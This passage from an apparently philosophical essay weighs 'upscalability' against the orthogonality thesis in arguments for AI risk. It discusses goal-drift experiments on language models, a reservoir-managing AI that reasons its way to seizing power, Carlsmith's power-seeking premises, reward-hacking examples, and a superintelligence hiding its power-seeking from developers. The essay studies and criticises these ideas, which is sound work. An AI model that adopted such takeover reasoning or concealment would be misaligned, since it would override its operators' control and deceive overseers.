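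*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and a more explicit prompt. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal under pressure for 30 rounds, with only minor fluctuations. The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been running badly. Each could see the original instructions and everything GPT-4o mini had done since. Several models that had kept to the goal on their own now continued GPT-4o mini's drift. Others seemed to recognise the right goal but did not pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted the drift across versions of the experiment.

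Both teams worked mainly with one simulation, and Menon and colleagues found that the effect of taking over from a weaker model depended heavily on the setting. Arike and colleagues also point out that they tested only goals given in a prompt, not goals acquired in training. A model may pursue profit when prompted to because training has made it obedient, in which case profit was not its final goal.

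The handover is nevertheless a small practical case of a more capable agent continuing a less capable agent's work. Whether the successors kept GPT-4o mini's goal depends on what that goal was. Some of them failed to keep the goal in its instructions, but those same successors kept rather well to whatever its trades were actually promoting.

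## What the premise contributes to arguments for AI risk

If a more capable agent can keep a weaker agent's goal, that is good or bad news depending on the goal. People who worry about AI mostly have in mind goals that give no weight to human beings, and they usually argue from orthogonality that a superintelligent AI could have such a goal. Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument with two premises, the orthogonality thesis and the claim that AI may become superintelligent, at which point humans lose control. Upscalability could replace orthogonality as a premise in this argument.

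### An argument for risk without orthogonality

The argument would then go as follows:

1. Some possible agent has a goal G that gives no weight to human welfare.
2. If an agent with G is possible, a far more intelligent agent with G is possible.
3. So a far more intelligent agent with G is possible.
4. Such an agent would seek power over people as a means to G.
5. Someone might build such an agent.
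6. So an AI might take power from humanity.

Step 1 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the agent has to be indifferent to people in everything it wants. A stamp collector may not think about human welfare while bidding at an auction, but she wouldn't poison the other bidders, because she cares about more than stamps. Armstrong suggests making an indifferent agent by taking an AI with the goals of a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in countries she never visits, then replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips". He admits that this is speculative.

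AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, shogi and Go, is a more realistic example. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts it as an agent that plans in pursuit of objectives, and it plainly has no concern for people. But step 2 is as doubtful for AlphaZero as for a thermostat, because nothing about the original program determines whether a far more intelligent version would want to win games or only to receive its internal signal for a win. Carlsmith doubts that there is a single "omnipotent" version of the similar program MuZero, or of the Coca-Cola company, his mother's dog or himself.

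The agents that most clearly don't care about people tend to have goals that are hard to extend to a superintelligence. Human goals are easier to extend, but nearly all humans care about somebody. A human-level paperclip maximiser would care about nobody, and its goal would not be hard to extend. Nobody has built one, but the argument only requires it to be possible, which it very probably is. The argument could also use a warlord who cared only about his own family, since a superintelligence with his goals would endanger everyone else.

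Upscalability does not support step 4, which is about what the agent would do. Suppose an AI runs a town's reservoir and only wants it to stay full for the next ten years. If the town stays in charge, the chance of this is 80%. If the AI took over the region's water supply, the reservoir would be certain to stay full, but if it tried and failed, the town would replace it and the chance would fall to 40%. If a takeover would work with probability q, trying gives a q + 0.4(1 − q) chance of a full reservoir, which is better than 80% when q is above two-thirds. So an AI with a 10% chance of taking over would leave the town in charge, while a far more intelligent AI with the same goal and a 90% chance would try to take over.

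An agent's record of harmless behaviour is therefore weak evidence about a more intelligent agent with the same goal. Carlsmith similarly notes that most people wouldn't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. In the comments on *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, one reader observed that AlphaZero uses all the processing power it gets but never seeks more. Another replied that AlphaZero isn't smart enough to do so, and that a version able to tamper with its own reward might fill planet-sized memory banks with 1s, its signal for a win.

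Step 4 can still fail, and Carlsmith treats it as an empirical claim with possible exceptions. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly supplies only one of two towns, but never considers plans that involve gaining power over people. He thinks training a system to understand how useful power is and still ignore it would be delicate but not impossible. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents are likely to seek power. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading theorems face five challenges. If he is right, step 4 has to rest on evidence about particular goals and circumstances.

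Step 5 requires an agent that people could build, but steps 1 to 3 establish at most that the agent could exist. Step 5 also requires a reason why anyone would build something so dangerous. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, offer several: developers might not take the danger seriously, competition might push them to hurry, or the system might appear safe until they released it.

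The conclusion contains the word "might", as does Müller and Cannon's summary of the standard argument in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, where a superintelligence is possible and might have a goal at odds with human existence. Many bad things might happen, so deciding how much to worry about this one requires estimating how likely people are to build such a system, how likely it is to have a harmful goal, and how likely it is to seek power and get it. Steps 1 to 3 only rule out one reason for thinking the risk is zero.

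### The same argument with a good goal

Steps 1 to 3 work just as well for a goal that favours human welfare. The charity worker in Armstrong's example wants to save lives before her goal is replaced with paperclips. She is a possible agent, so if upscalability is true, a far more intelligent agent could also want to save lives. Anyone who hopes to build a benevolent superintelligence needs this to be true. Upscalability therefore counts equally against the claim that every sufficiently intelligent AI would be good and the claim that every one would be dangerous.

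However, the two cases may not be equally easy, since a paperclip maximiser's goal probably survives a change of concepts better than a devoted parent's. Scaling up only one of a good person's goals is also risky. The malaria researcher wants to end the disease, but she also wants people to stay alive. An agent that wanted only to eliminate infections could do so by killing everyone who might catch malaria. To be benevolent, the more intelligent agent would have to share at least enough of her other goals to rule out solutions like this.

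At most, upscalability gives the case for AI risk an answer to people who think a smart AI would automatically be good. Armstrong quotes an online commentator, Paul Crowley, who jokingly wondered how strong a chess computer would have to become before it began to feed hungry people. Chess skill obviously has nothing to do with charity, but a believer in moral facts could reply that a chess computer isn't intelligent in the relevant way.

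This answer should change some people's estimates of AI risk much more than others'. Let s be the probability someone gives to the claim that high intelligence guarantees good goals, and let r be the probability of catastrophe if there is no such guarantee. Their estimate of the risk is (1 − s) × r. Refuting the guarantee reduces s to zero without changing r. If r is 10%, someone who thought the guarantee 95% likely should raise their estimate from 0.5% to 10%, while someone who thought it 20% likely should raise theirs only from 8% to 10%. The argument therefore matters most to people who were nearly sure of the guarantee. It gives no reason to set r at 10% rather than 1% or 50%.

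### Who has the burden of proof

A commenter on Armstrong's draft thought that defending orthogonality at all was a tactical mistake, because the thesis was "both stronger and weaker than we need". The commenter argued that nobody knew anything useful about which goals are compatible with enormous power to achieve them, so there was no reason to think that such power by itself made an agent more or less likely to share human values. In the commenter's view, the burden of proof lay with anyone who claimed that superintelligence reveals something about goals, and people worried about AI had made it look as if the burden was theirs by putting forward a thesis of their own.

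Orthogonality is stronger than the case for risk requires, because it covers almost every goal and a single harmful one would be enough for a disaster. Upscalability is also stronger than necessary, since step 2 is about one goal and would still hold if many others failed to scale up. The commenter did not explain how orthogonality is too weak, but the likely reason is that knowing which agents are possible is not enough to know what to expect from the AIs that people actually build.

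Another commenter replied that we do know something about the goals of a superintelligence, because it won't be a random sample from all possible minds. People will build it after a long and expensive effort, and their economy and society narrowly limit what they build. Its goals will probably come from its makers' goals, and the commenter expected them to cluster around making a profit and serving human beings.

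The first commenter accepted this as the specific argument they had asked for, but added that it didn't support the argument they had been attacking, that a superintelligence won't cover the universe in smiley faces because doing so would be stupid. They associated that argument with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The commenter seems right, because the filter connects intelligence with goals only because the same people produce both. Similarly, most very fast cars have seats that fit people, but the cars' speed doesn't make the seats fit, and someone could build a fast car without seats.

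A third commenter thought Goertzel was right about systems like the ones he worked on, which learn their goals in training along with human culture, including ideas about which goals are stupid. But Müller and Cannon's Go player illustrates that an AI can know what people would call stupid without caring.

Even a reliable filter might be less reassuring than it sounds, because a superintelligence that only wanted profit could be about as dangerous as one that wanted paperclips. Well-meaning designers can also end up with a system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Designers may reward the wrong thing. One program was trained to win a boat race by being rewarded for points, and it steered in circles to collect more of them. A system may also learn a goal that fits its training but not the world outside it. Researchers trained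 one system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which it kept doing in places where there were no monsters.

Someone who says that intelligence makes an AI good has to explain why, and those who think catastrophe is likely have to explain how a harmful goal would get through the filter, and how often. One commenter predicted that a typical AI researcher would read Armstrong's paper, agree that agents with arbitrary goals were possible, and say that their own approach would probably lead to a benevolent AI. Armstrong answered that the practical arguments would come later.

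### From possible to likely

*a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* complains that people often skip those practical arguments. The post distinguishes three claims:

- Almost any goal could in theory go with high intelligence.
- There is a substantial chance that AI will be hostile to human interests.
- Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, so AI is nearly certain to be hostile to human interests.

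According to the post, people worried about AI tend to argue only for possibility and then reason as if they had established one of the bolder claims.

The post offers little evidence that people misunderstand the orthogonality thesis. In one online poll, 14 of 16 people answered that orthogonality implied no relationship, or an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. But some may have taken "no relationship" to mean that neither logically implies the other. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The post's author guessed that between 20% and 80% of effective altruists who knew the thesis misunderstood it.

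Several commenters answered that experts do not reason this way. One called orthogonality "one little ingredient" of the case for AI safety, alongside instrumental convergence and the difficulty of specifying what we want. Another used it only to rebut the idea that a superintelligence would be very nice because smarter people tend to be nicer. That rebuttal requires only that a superintelligence might not be nice. But one reader admitted that, until they read the post, they had thought orthogonality was the main reason researchers were concerned.

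Another commenter warned against confusing a claim about all possible intelligent programs with a claim about the programs people will write. If we picked at random from all possible intelligent programs, a program's intelligence might be no guide to its goals. But programmers don't pick at random, and they don't want to die. This commenter was still pessimistic about AI, for other reasons. Another reader, borrowing an example from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, said that people could in principle give cars any goal, but that this has almost no bearing on what cars will do.

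The post lists ways in which intelligence and good goals might go together in practice. Almost all developers want an AI that is compatible with human life, and such an AI may not be much harder to make than one that isn't. The easiest way to build a superintelligence might be to copy human brains. An AI might also be unable to predict social behaviour well without developing a real sense of social responsibility. These could all be true even if every harmful goal scaled up perfectly, because they concern which agents people will build.

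The risk also depends on the number of AIs. One commenter worried that a thousand might turn out well and "the 1042nd" might not. If each new system independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 1,042 systems would cause one would be 1 − 0.999^1,042, or about 65%. In practice the systems would not be independent, since developers learn from failures and copy one another's methods, so the total risk could be higher or lower.

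Bales and colleagues discuss Goertzel's point that orthogonality, even if true, would be irrelevant to safety if high intelligence were compatible with most goals but not with the ones future systems will actually have. Similarly, upscalability helps predict risk only if it applies to goals that developers are likely to produce, by accident or on purpose. Critics can also make the mistake of considering all possible goals rather than the likely ones. As Bales and colleagues note, the philosopher Gallow reached some of his negative results about instrumental convergence by assuming that an AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires.

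### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith's report is an example of a case for risk that is about probability from the start. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans using a model of the world good enough to show what power could do for them. His six premises are that, by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
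2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do a great deal of damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
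6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He estimates the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the estimates to get the probability that all six are true. In 2021 the result was about 5%, and a year later he raised it to over 10%. He put the first premise at about 65%, which implies that in 2021 the other five together had a probability of about 8% (0.05/0.65) given the first.

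None of these premises depends on upscalability. The third comes closest, because it would be false if highly capable systems could only have good goals. But Carlsmith's harmful systems acquire their goals in their own training, and he doesn't derive those goals by asking what a weaker agent would want if it were more intelligent. In one of his examples, developers train an AI to find its way out of mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit. As the AI becomes skilled at navigating mazes, it may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. In a maze where the arrow isn't at the exit, it will then skilfully go to the wrong place.

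He also asks how a system would behave with the abilities it actually has, rather than defining a safe AI as one whose goals we would be happy to see pursued with unlimited ability. If its designers want to improve it, he thinks they should ask what a particular method of improvement, such as more training or more computing power, would do. This is sensible, since it avoids the question of what an agent with limited abilities, such as a dog, would want if it were omnipotent.

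His systems only have to beat the best humans at some important tasks, so his argument also doesn't require an agent far more intelligent than any human. Bales and colleagues add that software is easy to copy, so AIs could become powerful through their numbers, or because people gave them control of useful things like military drones. If so, a harmful goal could be dangerous without scaling up very far.

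One remedy that Carlsmith considers depends on something like upscalability. Developers might keep today's systems safe by limiting what they can do, but they will have strong incentives to make their best systems more capable, so methods that work only on limited systems may become obsolete. He suggests using fairly capable, well-behaved systems to find better methods for the next generation. This can succeed only if more capable systems can have acceptable goals. He warns that it might still fail, because the systems might have no adequate plan to offer, or developers might have to build still more capable ones before they know how to make them safe.

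### Goals that only a superintelligence could have

Orthogonality has one advantage over upscalability in arguments for AI risk. If the starting agents are humans or human-level AIs, upscalability does not cover goals that are too complex for them but that a superintelligence could have.

A survey of weaker agents' goals could therefore miss dangerous goals that only more intelligent agents can have. A complete list of what cows want would include grass, water and the company of the herd, but not a shorter drive to the airport, which might lead someone to build a motorway across their field. Similarly, a superintelligence might want to arrange matter in a way that humans have no concept for, and this might require the atoms of our cities.

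Suppose we surveyed 1,000 goals that human-level agents could have and found that ten were harmful. Suppose also that a superintelligence could have any of these goals or any of 9,000 others. If none of the new goals were harmful, the harmful share would be ten in 10,000, or 0.1%. If all of them were, it would be 9,010 in 10,000, or 90.1%. The survey is compatible with either share and with anything in between. Even the true share would not be the probability that an AI has a harmful goal, since developers do not choose an AI's goals at random from all the possible ones.

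Training could produce goals of this kind by accident. Carlsmith notes that evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting things like sex and status, partly because nobody had the concept of a gene until recently. A system that understood far more than its trainers might come to pursue something that correlated with good results in training and that its trainers had no word for. The trainers could not test for this goal directly, and tests on weaker models would not help much if those models could not represent it.

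Some of the new goals might be good. A superintelligence might want something better for us than we know how to ask for, as parents can want an education for a child too young to know what one is. Goals beyond our understanding make the risk harder to estimate, but they don't in themselves make it higher or lower.

The premise may also matter less than it seems, because an agent with an incomprehensible goal could still have familiar reasons to seek money, computers and protection from being switched off. A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested that very advanced AIs might all seem to us to have strangely similar values, because we would see only these shared means. Their true goals might concern the end of the universe and be "essentially unknowable to us". Developers could then watch for attempts to gain power without knowing what the power was for. But they would have to catch those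 attempts early, and a system intelligent enough to have such a goal might also be good at hiding them.
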